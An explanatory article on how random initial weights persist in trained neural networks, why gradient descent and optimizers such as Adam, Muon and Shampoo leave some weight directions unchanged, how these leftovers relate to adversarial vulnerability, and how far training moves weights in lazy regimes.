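# Leftover initialization and unused directions in the weights of trained neural networks

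## What a trained weight matrix contains

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, most of them weights. The weights start at random values. Training then changes them in many small steps meant to reduce the network's errors at some task, such as sorting pictures into categories or predicting the next word of a text.

A trained weight matrix may still contain part of its random starting values, called the *initialization residue*. It may also contain weights that have no effect because earlier stages of the network never produce the signals they would respond to. Neither kind of weight necessarily harms the network's performance. Both matter in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out from a network's internals which algorithm it runs, because a weight that does nothing can look just like one that does something.

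### Layers and activations

A network processes its input in stages, or layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, the *activation* vector, and turns it into another list for the next layer. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, write the operation of layer $i$ as

$$a_i = f(W_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the incoming activation vector, $W_i$ is the layer's weight matrix, $b_i$ is a vector of additional adjustable numbers called biases, and $f$ is a simple function applied to each number separately. $f$ is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each row of $W_i$ holds the weights by which one neuron multiplies the incoming numbers before adding them up, and each column corresponds to one incoming number.

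One network that Thamm and colleagues trained takes a small colour image as 3,072 numbers, passes it through three layers of 512 neurons and outputs ten numbers, one per image category. Its first weight matrix has 512 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 1.57 million weights, and its second has 262,144 weights. The weights affect the output only when each matrix multiplies an activation vector, so how a matrix would transform vectors it never receives has no effect on the output.

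### Random starting values

If every weight started at zero, all the neurons in a layer would perform the same computation. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains that a layer of 512 neurons would then behave as if it had one. Training would not make the neurons differ, because identical neurons receive identical corrections. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the same holds for any constant starting value, although dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random, would make them differ. Tiny irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic can also do this. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) tested a network with no other source of difference between its neurons, and in several runs the differences developed too slowly for the network to recover fully within 200 passes through the data.

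Practitioners therefore draw each weight independently from a distribution with mean zero and variance of about $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer. Each neuron adds up $n$ products, so if the inputs have a typical size of 1 and each weight has variance $1/n$, the sum has variance $n \times 1/n = 1$, however wide the layer is. If the weights had variance 1, the typical size of the sum would be $\sqrt{n}$, about 23 for a layer with 512 inputs, and later layers would enlarge the signal again. *Dive into Deep Learning* demonstrates this growth by multiplying a 4 by 4 matrix by a hundred random matrices with entries of variance 1, which produces extremely large numbers.

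For a language model layer with 2,048 inputs, the $1/n$ rule for variance gives a standard deviation of about 0.022. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead set the standard deviation to $1/n$, or about 0.0005, and got a lower prediction error at every size up to 1.5 billion parameters. At the largest size, the error fell by only 0.003 until they also changed two other components of the network. Because these initial weights are about 45 times smaller, they can also leave much less residue in the trained matrix.

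### What training adds

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are, the loss. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. A procedure known as backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output layer backwards, as Wójcik (2018), in *Random Projection in Deep Neural Networks*, describes. A gradient step then moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

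$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, G_t,$$

where $G_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

For a single training example, each weight's entry in $G_t$ is the product of the activation that the weight multiplies and the sensitivity of the loss to the sum that the weight feeds into. If the activation is zero on some example, that example does not move the weight. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) derives the corresponding formula for the network's outputs.

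Adding up all the steps gives the final matrix:

$$W_T = W_0 + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = -\eta \sum_t G_t.$$

Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, and $\Delta W$ can include that shrinkage. No step overwrites the starting matrix, so $W_0$ disappears only to the extent that the updates add up to its negative. The updates may be much too small to cancel it. *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (2020) separated the initial weights from the learned changes in recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another, and found that the changes were small compared with the initial connections.

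The coefficient of $W_0$ in $W_T$ measures the residue:

$$r = \frac{\langle W_T, W_0 \rangle}{\lVert W_0 \rVert^2}.$$

The coefficient $r$ is the sum of the products of matching entries in $W_T$ and $W_0$, divided by the sum of the squared entries of $W_0$. $W_T$ therefore equals $r W_0$ plus a remainder whose inner product with $W_0$ is zero. Before training, $r$ is 1, and it reaches 0 if the updates exactly cancel the initial matrix's overall contribution. Two unrelated random 512 by 512 matrices with equal variance typically give a coefficient within a few thousandths of zero, so even a value of 0.05 would be a clear trace of the initialization.

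The coefficient is easy to misread as a share of the matrix. Suppose that the updates have no overlap with $W_0$ and three times its norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). Then $r$ is still 1, yet the initial matrix supplies only a tenth of the squared norm of the final one. The coefficient is also an average over directions, and the average can hide a great deal. Take

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ -0.6 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

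Training has replaced the first column with a perpendicular one and left the second unchanged, as would happen if the second input were zero on every training example. The first column contributes $0.24 - 0.24 = 0$ to the numerator and the second contributes 0.25. The denominator is 0.5, so $r = 0.5$. Halving every entry of $W_0$ would also give 0.5, even though it would shrink both columns equally instead of replacing one and keeping the other.

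In a real network, the directions that training leaves unchanged need not align with single columns of the weight matrix. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, analysed a one-layer linear network and found that the initial weights decay exponentially along input directions in which the training data vary and remain unchanged along the others.

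Residue in this sense is a property of the weights. A network's behaviour can depend on its initialization even if no trace of $W_0$ remains in the weights, because the starting point may determine which solution training reaches. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) studies this broader dependence by varying the initialization scale of image classifiers.

### Directions and their strengths

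Since a matrix can act differently on different directions, it helps to have a way of listing them. The singular value decomposition does this. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts, each with one input direction, one output direction and a strength, the singular value. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. Consider

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

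This matrix turns the vector $(1, 1)$ into $(3, -3)$, which is three times as long, and turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 1)$, which has the same length as before. The singular values are therefore 3 and 1, and the decomposition is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ -1.5 & -1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first part depends only on the input's component along $(1, 1)$, and the second only on its component along $(1, -1)$. Each part has rank one, so all its outputs lie on a single line.

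The decomposition does not use the activations. If every vector that reached this layer pointed along $(1, -1)$, the part with strength 3 would always multiply zero, and deleting it would not change any output, even though it would still have the largest singular value.

### Changed by training and used by the network

Whether training changed a weight and whether the network uses it are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers are possible. Comparing the weight with its saved starting value shows whether training changed it. Finding out whether the network uses it requires altering the weight and checking whether the outputs change on the inputs of interest.

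| | The network does not use it | The network uses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Training left it unchanged** | A weight on a corner pixel that is black in every training image | The random hidden weights of a network in which training adjusts only the biases |
| **Training changed it** | Perhaps: neurons that respond to one class of image, formed early and not needed later | The connection by which the text fragment "IN" makes "E" a more likely continuation |

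The corner pixel comes from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. The digits sit in the middle, so the corner pixels are always zero, and their weights keep their initial random values unless weight decay shrinks them. *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, a tutorial for the scikit-learn programming library, draws each neuron's first-layer weights as a small picture and suggests that weights which look unstructured may not have been used at all. The tutorial also notes that longer training would make the weights much smoother, so a grainy picture is weak evidence by itself, since it can equally mean that training stopped early.

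All of a network's signal can pass through weights that training never changed. In an experiment in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024), 10,000 ReLU neurons received MNIST images through random weights with a standard deviation of 1/28. Training adjusted the biases and left those weights fixed. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) also leaves the weights at their random values and searches for a subset of connections to keep. In large enough networks, this subset approaches the accuracy of a trained network.

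The example of something learned but no longer used is less certain. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra describes neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Preventing these neurons from forming during training improves performance. Saphra suggests that they may be vestigial, a product of early training that the final network does not need. The intervention shows that a network can do well without these neurons, but where they do form, they could well still influence the finished network's outputs.

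*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* provides a direct measurement for the last cell. It breaks a one-layer language model into connections between pieces of text and estimates how much each connection affects the predictions and whether it lowers the loss. Many of these connections are products of several weight matrices. Among the connections from "IN" to possible next pieces, the one to "E", which helps the model complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", has the second-largest effect. The largest by raw size points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Its effect is about a thousand times smaller than the largest effects among connections from "IN", and that effect makes the predictions worse. This connection doesn't fit neatly into either column of the table, because use is a matter of degree and a weight can influence the output without helping.

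These distinctions matter most to someone who has only the weights. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) contrasts interpretability based on activations, which needs large collections of inputs, with interpretability based on inspecting the weights directly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) takes the second approach, giving a language model another network's weights as text without letting it run that network. Someone with only the weights lacks both the starting values that would show what training changed and the activations that would show what the network uses. The size of the weights is not enough to identify the unused ones, since the weights on a black corner pixel can be as large as those on a pixel in the middle of the digit. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameters which take no part in the computation can hide the structure of those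 that do, and methods that split a network's weights into components have to account for these parameters too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies an easier case, language models in which most weights are exactly zero. Even there, an explanation of a single weight is tested by whether it correctly predicts when that weight is active on text that was not used to produce the explanation.

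## Why gradient descent leaves some weight directions unchanged

The weight on a pixel that is black in every training image keeps its starting value because its gradient is always zero. A combination of weights can also keep its starting value, even while each weight in it changes. Both cases follow from the form of a weight matrix's gradient.

### The gradient of a layer

Let $a$ be the activation vector that a layer receives for one training example, and let $\delta_j$ be the rate at which the loss $L$ changes with the $j$th sum in $z = Wa + b$. Raising the weight $W_{jk}$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ raises $z_j$ by $\epsilon a_k$ and changes no other sum, so

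$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{jk}} = \delta_j\, a_k, \qquad \text{or, for the whole matrix,} \qquad G = \delta a^\top.$$

Backpropagation supplies the error vector $\delta$. The matrix $\delta a^\top$ is an outer product, which means that every row is a multiple of $a$ and every column is a multiple of $\delta$. For a batch of $B$ examples, the gradient is the average

$$G = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \delta_i a_i^\top.$$

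Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023) derive this form in *GradOrth* for a linear layer with squared error, where $\delta$ is the prediction minus the target. They point out that the form also holds for any fully connected layer, including those in networks with ReLUs, and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, although $\delta$ is calculated differently.

Every row of $G$ is therefore a combination of the layer's input vectors, and every column is a combination of the error vectors. Suppose that a direction $v$ is perpendicular to every input that the layer receives during training. Then $a_i^\top v = 0$ for each example, so $Gv = 0$ at each step, and

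$$W_T\, v = W_0\, v.$$

The layer's response to $v$ stays the same however long training runs. By the same argument, if an output direction $u$ is perpendicular to every error vector, then $u^\top W_T = u^\top W_0$.

Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, does not change this, because a sum of past gradients has its rows and columns in the same spans. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) applies this fact to linear least-squares problems with more weights than examples, which have infinitely many perfect solutions. Gradient descent from zero, with or without momentum, reaches the solution with the smallest norm, because that is the only one in the input span. From any other starting point, it reaches the same solution plus the part of the starting vector perpendicular to the data.

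The last layer of a classifier is an example of unchanged directions on the output side. With ten categories and cross-entropy loss, the error vector is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list that has 1 for the correct category and 0 elsewhere. Both lists sum to 1, so the entries of every error vector sum to 0, and training never changes the sum of the weight matrix's ten rows. This part of the initialization remains but doesn't affect the predictions, because adding the same vector to all ten rows changes every score by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

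The span of the inputs cannot have more dimensions than there are training examples. Advani and Saxe call the remaining directions the frozen subspace. They also consider a network with a fixed, random hidden layer, where only the output layer is trained. With $P$ examples and $N_h$ hidden neurons, at least $N_h - P$ directions of the output weights never change, so once $N_h$ exceeds $P$, widening the hidden layer adds only frozen directions. A large language model trains on far more pieces of text than any of its layers has inputs, so this count does not guarantee that the model has any frozen directions.

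### A neuron with three inputs

Take a single linear neuron with starting weights $(0.5, -0.3, 0.8)$, and suppose that all its inputs lie in the plane spanned by $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$. In other words, the first and third inputs are always equal. The starting weights split into

$$(0.5, -0.3, 0.8) = 0.65\,(1, 0, 1) - 0.3\,(0, 1, 0) - 0.15\,(1, 0, -1).$$

The neuron's output for the input $(1, 0, 1)$ is 1.3. If the target is 2, the error is $-0.7$, and a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 adds 0.07 to both the first and the third weight. The difference between them remains $-0.3$.

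If training continues until the neuron gives 2 for $(1, 0, 1)$ and 1 for $(0, 1, 0)$, the weights end at $(0.85, 1, 1.15)$. All three weights have changed, so comparing each with its starting value would not show that anything stayed fixed. But the component $-0.15\,(1, 0, -1)$ is the same as it was at initialization. For the input $(1, 0, -1)$, which never occurs in training, the neuron gives $0.85 - 1.15 = -0.3$, as it did before training. This response depends only on the initialization. If the weights had started at zero, they would have ended at $(1, 1, 1)$, and the neuron would have given 0 for this input.

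### Blank pixels and other constant inputs

In a network trained on MNIST, some frozen directions correspond to single weights. According to *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019), 65 of the 784 pixels are zero in all 70,000 images. A first layer of 512 neurons has 33,280 weights connected to these pixels, and gradient descent never changes them.

That count is correct only if black pixels reach the network as zeros. Many training scripts first subtract the average brightness of the data set from every pixel, which turns a permanently black pixel into a constant negative number. A neuron's weight on that pixel then receives a gradient, but its weights on the other 64 permanently black pixels receive the same gradient. All 65 weights change by the same amount, so the differences between them keep their initial values.

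An input that stays constant during training acts as a second bias. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) analyses a network with such an input. The weight on that input and the bias have the same gradient, so the difference between them stays at its initial value. If the input takes another value after training, the network's output depends partly on that difference.

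### Directions that vary only slightly

Real data varies at least slightly along most directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 153 directions account for 95 percent of the variance of MNIST. The other 631 account for the remaining 5 percent, so on average each has about 1/78 as much variance as one of the first 153. Gradient descent does change the weights along these low-variance directions, but slowly.

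For a linear neuron trained on half the squared error, the speed has a simple formula. Let $C$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the inputs $x$, and let $w^*$ be the best-fitting weights. The average gradient is $C(w - w^*)$. Along an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $s$, a gradient step multiplies the gap between the weight and its best value by $1 - \eta s$. After many small steps,

$$\text{gap}_T \approx \text{gap}_0\; e^{-sA}, \qquad A = \sum_t \eta_t,$$

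where $A$ is the accumulated learning rate. The eigenvalue $s$ is the mean squared input along that direction, which equals the variance when the inputs average zero.

| Accumulated learning rate $A$ | Gap left when $s = 1$ | Gap left when $s = 0.000001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99.9999% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.999% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 37% |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the direction in the third row takes 10,000 steps and the one in the last row takes ten million. The learning rate cannot be much larger, because the weights diverge once $\eta s$ exceeds 2 in the direction with the largest $s$.

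The weight along each direction ends at $(1 - e^{-sA})\,w^* + e^{-sA}\,w_0$, so a fraction $e^{-sA}$ of its initial value $w_0$ remains. For a linear layer with many random starting weights, the residue coefficient $r$ is roughly the average of this fraction over all input directions. If the inputs barely vary along nine tenths of the directions, $r$ stays near 0.9 even though the layer may have learned everything useful about the other tenth.

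A weight direction may be weak because its inputs are always small or because they are rarely nonzero. An input that is always 0.001 has a mean square of 0.000001, and so does an input that is 1 on one example in a million and 0 on the rest. *Signal Frequency Imbalance and Ill-Conditioning* studies rare inputs and finds that they slow training only with large batches, where averaging over many examples suppresses progress along the corresponding directions.

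Leaving a weak direction unlearned can avoid some error when the targets contain noise. The best fit to the training data along such a direction is mostly a fit to that noise, and Advani and Saxe show that the resulting error grows in proportion to $1/s$. But the random starting value remains, and it adds error on any new input that varies more in that direction than the training data did. In a simulation from *Minnorm training* (2018), the test error of a network with a frozen subspace increased with the scale of the initial weights. Removing the frozen weights by hand improved performance. A training method designed to shrink them eventually did as well, and gave the same test error whatever the initial scale.

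Squared error simplifies the mathematics, but the slowdown also occurs in logistic regression, a linear classifier. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for this model, the number of steps needed along low-variance directions grows with the ratio of the high variance to the low one. Its example is a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and is enough to classify most cases, while the presence of a beak varies little but is needed to identify hummingbirds. The classifier quickly learns to use wing length and reaches a low loss long before its weight on the beak approaches the best value.

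### Hidden layers

The first layer's inputs are the data, so their span stays the same throughout training. A hidden layer receives activations that change as the earlier layers learn, so a weight direction there stays unchanged only if it is perpendicular to the activations at every training step.

Suppose a neuron in a hidden layer receives $(1, 0.2)$ early in training, and the earlier layers then change so that it receives $(1, 0)$ afterwards. The early steps change the second weight, and the later steps leave it alone. Its final value differs from its random starting value, but the finished network doesn't use it. Examining only the final activations would therefore overstate how much of the matrix is untouched initialization. Those activations do show which directions the network no longer uses. Why they miss some directions depends on the earlier layers.

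ReLUs also make it less common for weight directions in hidden layers to stay exactly unchanged. Images confined to a plane span only two dimensions. But each neuron in a ReLU layer switches on in a different part of the plane, so the layer's activations can span many more dimensions.

### Adam, Muon and Shampoo

Adam, the default optimizer in much of deep learning, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, the gradient's magnitude cancels and only its sign remains, so each weight with a nonzero gradient moves by almost exactly the learning rate.

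Take a neuron with two inputs, starting weights $(0.2, 0.1)$ and a single training example, the input $(3, 1)$ with target 2.7. Gradient descent can move only along $(3, 1)$ and ends at $(0.8, 0.3)$. The response to the perpendicular input $(1, -3)$ is $-0.1$ before and after. Adam's first step is along $(1, 1)$, which equals

$$0.4\,(3, 1) - 0.2\,(1, -3)$$

and so has a component outside the input span. The two gradients always stay in the ratio 3 to 1, so the later steps follow the same line, and the weights end at $(0.7, 0.6)$. The response to $(1, -3)$ is now $-1.1$.

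Adam has changed the response to $(1, -3)$ but has not erased its initial value. The change of $-1$ depends on how far the output for $(3, 1)$ was from its target, and would have been the same for any initial response to $(1, -3)$. Since the loss does not depend on this response, the gradient does not push the initial value towards zero. Under Adam, a direction outside the input span can therefore contain its full starting value plus a side effect of training.

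Wilson and colleagues use an artificial classification task to show how much harm the by-product can do. The first feature equals the label ($+1$ or $-1$), the next two are always 1, and each remaining feature belongs to a single training example. AdaGrad, a related method, gives the first three features equal weights. On new data, the two constant features outweigh the informative one, so the classifier labels everything positive. Stochastic gradient descent makes no errors on the same task unless negative examples greatly outnumber positive ones.

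How far Adam departs from gradient descent also depends on the batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies linear classifiers on data that a linear boundary can separate. For one structured family of such data, gradient descent approaches a direction that is a combination of the training inputs. Adam approaches the same direction when it uses one example per step, but a different direction when it uses the full data set. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) notes that for adaptive methods such as AdaGrad, the final direction can also depend on the starting point and the step size.

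Weights on inputs that are always zero do not change, even under Adam. Their gradient is zero at every step, and Adam adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, so the step is zero too. When an input is very small but not zero, Adam's division cancels the size of the weight's gradient, so the weight moves about as fast as any other unless the gradient is smaller than that constant. The rates in the table above therefore do not apply to Adam.

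Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, stays inside the spans. It forms a momentum matrix $M$ from past gradients, writes it in terms of its singular value decomposition as $U \Sigma V^\top$, and steps along $UV^\top$. As *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) explains, this sets every nonzero singular value to 1 and keeps the input and output subspaces of $M$. In practice Muon approximates the result by repeating a formula given in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026):

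$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2 X.$$

Every term ends in $X$, so if $Xv = 0$ before the update, $Xv$ is still 0 afterwards. In the example with input $(3, 1)$, Muon moves the weights along $(3, 1)$, as gradient descent does.

Within the spans, however, Muon makes the weights change at more similar speeds in different directions. They move nearly as far where the gradient is weak as where it is strong, if the approximation has enough repetitions to raise the weak direction's singular value to about 1. With the usual five repetitions and $a \approx 3.44$, a very small singular value grows about 485-fold. One that starts at a millionth of the matrix's norm reaches only 0.0005, so the weights remain almost unchanged in extremely weak directions. Muon does make a difference in moderately weak directions, and *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End* (2025) finds that it learns rare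 classes better than Adam and spreads the strength of the weight matrices more evenly over directions.

Shampoo, an older optimizer, preserves frozen directions as Muon does. It multiplies the gradient on each side by a matrix computed from past gradients. The input-side matrix is an inverse root of the sum of all past $G^\top G$ plus a small multiple of the identity. If no input has ever had a component along $v$, each $G^\top G$ sends $v$ to zero, so this matrix only rescales $v$. The gradient still sends the rescaled $v$ to zero, so the response to $v$ does not change.

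This result holds only if each optimizer treats the weight matrix as a whole. Large-scale implementations sometimes divide a matrix into blocks and process each separately. If the two weights in the example were separate blocks, both Muon and Shampoo would step along $(1, 1)$, as Adam does. In practice, the optimizers also differ by degree. *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* measures how unequal the singular values of the updates are, and reports a spread of about 12 for Adam and 2 to 3 for SOAP, a relative of Shampoo, while Muon's values are almost exactly 1.

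### Data confined to a subspace

Melamed and colleagues worked out what frozen weights do to a classifier when the input leaves the training subspace. They consider a network with $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden ReLU neurons,

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x),$$

whose sign is the predicted label. The first-layer weights start with variance $1/d$. The output weights $u_i$ are $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ and stay fixed. Gradient descent, with or without random batches, trains the first layer on data that lie in a subspace of dimension $d - \ell$, which leaves $\ell$ directions perpendicular to all the data.

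Along those directions, the trained weights are still independent random numbers, so their combined effect is easy to estimate. Near a data point, the output changes at a rate given by the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the $k$ neurons that are active there. The part of this sum perpendicular to the data has $\ell$ random coordinates, each with variance $k/(md)$. Melamed and colleagues prove that its length is at least

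$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$. For 784 inputs, data in a 32-dimensional subspace and half the neurons active, the bound is about 0.49. Widening the network does not reduce it if the active fraction stays the same.

A steep slope suggests that a small change to the input could flip the label, but the slope might not continue far enough. A second theorem proves that such a change exists. The theorem also gives the direction of the change, which is the sum of the frozen parts of all the neurons, each with a sign that depends on the neuron's output weight. In high dimensions, independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so this sum has a positive overlap with each signed frozen part. Moving the input in this direction increases the activity of neurons that push the output toward the opposite label, but not of those that push it toward the current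 one. Apart from its sign, the same direction works for every data point. These changes are adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that alter a network's prediction, and they do not make the input look any more like the other class.

The second theorem requires many more unused directions than neurons: $\ell \geq 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. With 784 inputs, that allows at most three hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues attribute the condition to their method of proof, and the theorem on the slope does not require it. The claim that the perturbations are small is also asymptotic. For the data points closest to the decision boundary, the proof bounds the perturbation size by a multiple of $\log^2 d$, while a typical input has length $\sqrt{d}$. At $d = 784$, $\log^2 d$ is about 44 and $\sqrt{d}$ is 28, so the theory does not show whether the perturbations are small for images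 of MNIST's size.

Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions, then searched for the smallest change that would flip the label of each of 200 points. When they divided the first layer's initial weights by a larger factor, it took larger perturbations perpendicular to the data to flip a label, while the size needed within the data subspace stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the leftover initial weights caused the vulnerability to perpendicular perturbations. In smaller demonstrations, networks with up to five layers showed the same pattern, even when all the layers were trained.

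In the theory, a smaller initialization helps because it limits the slope perpendicular to the data, which is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$ when the initial standard deviation is $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from $1/\sqrt{d}$ to $1/(d\sqrt{2})$ brings this bound below $1/\sqrt{d}$, and changing the label would then take a perturbation comparable in size to the input itself. L2 regularization, which adds a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights to the loss, also shrinks the frozen components. It multiplies them by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, so $T$ steps have the same effect on them as multiplying their initial values by $(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$.

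*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) extends this analysis by relating the strength of attacks to the gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) extends it by proving that two-layer networks are almost linear in directions perpendicular to the data, over the distance from a data point to an adversarial example. The slope at a data point therefore predicts the network's output farther along those directions better than one would expect for a ReLU network, which has many kinks.

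Haldar and colleagues assumed that the data vary only slightly in some directions, rather than lying exactly in a subspace, which is closer to real data. They trained networks on full MNIST images for 1,000 passes. The loss was close to zero after about ten, but resistance to adversarial perturbations kept improving, as expected if weights along the low-variance directions were still converging. An optimizer that takes larger steps where the loss curves less sped up the improvement. Networks trained with it reached about 80 percent accuracy under perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, compared with 3.5 percent in an earlier study of ordinary training.

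That figure may be too favourable. The attack used to obtain it finds perturbations by following the gradient of the loss, which can become too small to follow once the loss is nearly zero. Networks with batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics from each batch, did not improve with longer training, so slow convergence cannot be the whole explanation. Slow convergence still offers a reason why adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed inputs, works better than ordinary training. The perturbations add variance in directions where the original data have almost none, so gradient descent can train the weights in those directions.

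## How far training moves weights from their starting values

Training may change the weights only a little compared with their starting values, even along directions in which the data vary. The size of this relative change depends on the network's width, the scale of its output, the learning rate, the length of the run and how the change is measured.

### The linear approximation

Let $f(x; w)$ be the output of a network with a single output, where the vector $w$ collects all the weights. If the weights stay close enough to their starting values $w_0$, then

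$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla f(x; w_0) \cdot (w - w_0),$$

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though it can still be a complicated function of the input. Training is *lazy* when this approximation holds from beginning to end.

On half the squared error, a gradient step moves the weights by $-\eta \sum_i (f(x_i) - y_i)\, \nabla f(x_i; w_0)$, where $y_i$ is the target for example $x_i$. Putting this into the approximation gives the change in the output for any input $x$:

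$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_i K(x, x_i)\,(f(x_i) - y_i), \qquad K(x, x') = \nabla f(x; w_0) \cdot \nabla f(x'; w_0).$$

$K$ is the *neural tangent kernel*, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It measures how much a step that raises the output for $x'$ also raises the output for $x$. In lazy training the kernel stays fixed, because it uses only the gradients at $w_0$. The training errors then shrink exponentially, as they do for a single linear neuron, and the kernel's eigenvalues set the rates. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the network can fit its training data perfectly while its weights stay close to $w_0$.

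### Why each weight moves less in a wider network

Take a network with $m$ hidden ReLU neurons,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_j \max(0,\, w_j \cdot x),$$

where each $u_j$ is fixed at $+1$ or $-1$ at random, the entries of $w_j$ start with variance 1, and $x$ has length 1. Each sum $w_j \cdot x$ then has a typical starting size of 1. The factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ keeps the initial output at about the same size however many neurons there are.

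Suppose that training has to raise the output for one input by 1. About half the neurons are active, and gradient descent moves the sum of each active neuron by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of $u_j$. If that amount is $2/\sqrt{m}$, the output rises by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \times \frac{m}{2} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{m}} = 1.$$

Each active sum moves by 0.2 with 100 neurons and by only 0.02 with 10,000, yet the output changes just as much. The neurons' starting contributions have random signs and largely cancel, whereas the changes all push the output the same way.

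The linear approximation also improves with width. A ReLU neuron's gradient for this input changes only if the neuron switches on or off. A movement of 0.2 switches off about 4 percent of the neurons, while a movement of 0.02 switches off about 0.4 percent, so the wider network's kernel hardly changes.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved that gradient descent can train a deep ReLU network to fit its data while the weights stay near their initialization, where the network behaves like its tangent kernel. The required width is polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between two examples, whereas Jacot and colleagues had needed infinite width. But the polynomials are large, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their result might not apply directly to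 networks of practical size.

### Scaling the output

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed in 2019 that multiplying a model's output $f$ by a large constant $\alpha$ can cause lazy training, as great width can. To change $\alpha f$ by 1, training has to change $f$ by only $1/\alpha$, so the weights move a distance proportional to $1/\alpha$. The curvature of $f$ causes an error proportional to $1/\alpha^2$ in its linear approximation, so the error in $\alpha f$ is proportional to $1/\alpha$.

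A model with one weight shows the effect of output scale. Let its output be $\alpha(w^2 - 1)$, with $w$ starting at 1 and a target output of 1. If $\alpha = 1$, the weight ends at 1.414, whereas the linear approximation predicts 1.5. If $\alpha = 100$, it ends at 1.00499, and the prediction is 1.005. The larger scale makes the weight move about 83 times less and cuts the prediction error from 21 percent of the movement to 0.25 percent. Subtracting 1 inside the brackets makes the initial output zero. Without it, the initial output would be $\alpha$, and with a large $\alpha$ the weight would have to move much further to reach the target.

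Shrinking the output makes training move the weights further. If the ReLU network above had the factor $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$, each active sum would have to move by 2 at any width, which is more than its typical starting size. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) notes that rescaling the output this way, with a matching change to the learning rate, turns a lazy setup into one that learns features at any width.

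### Which networks train lazily

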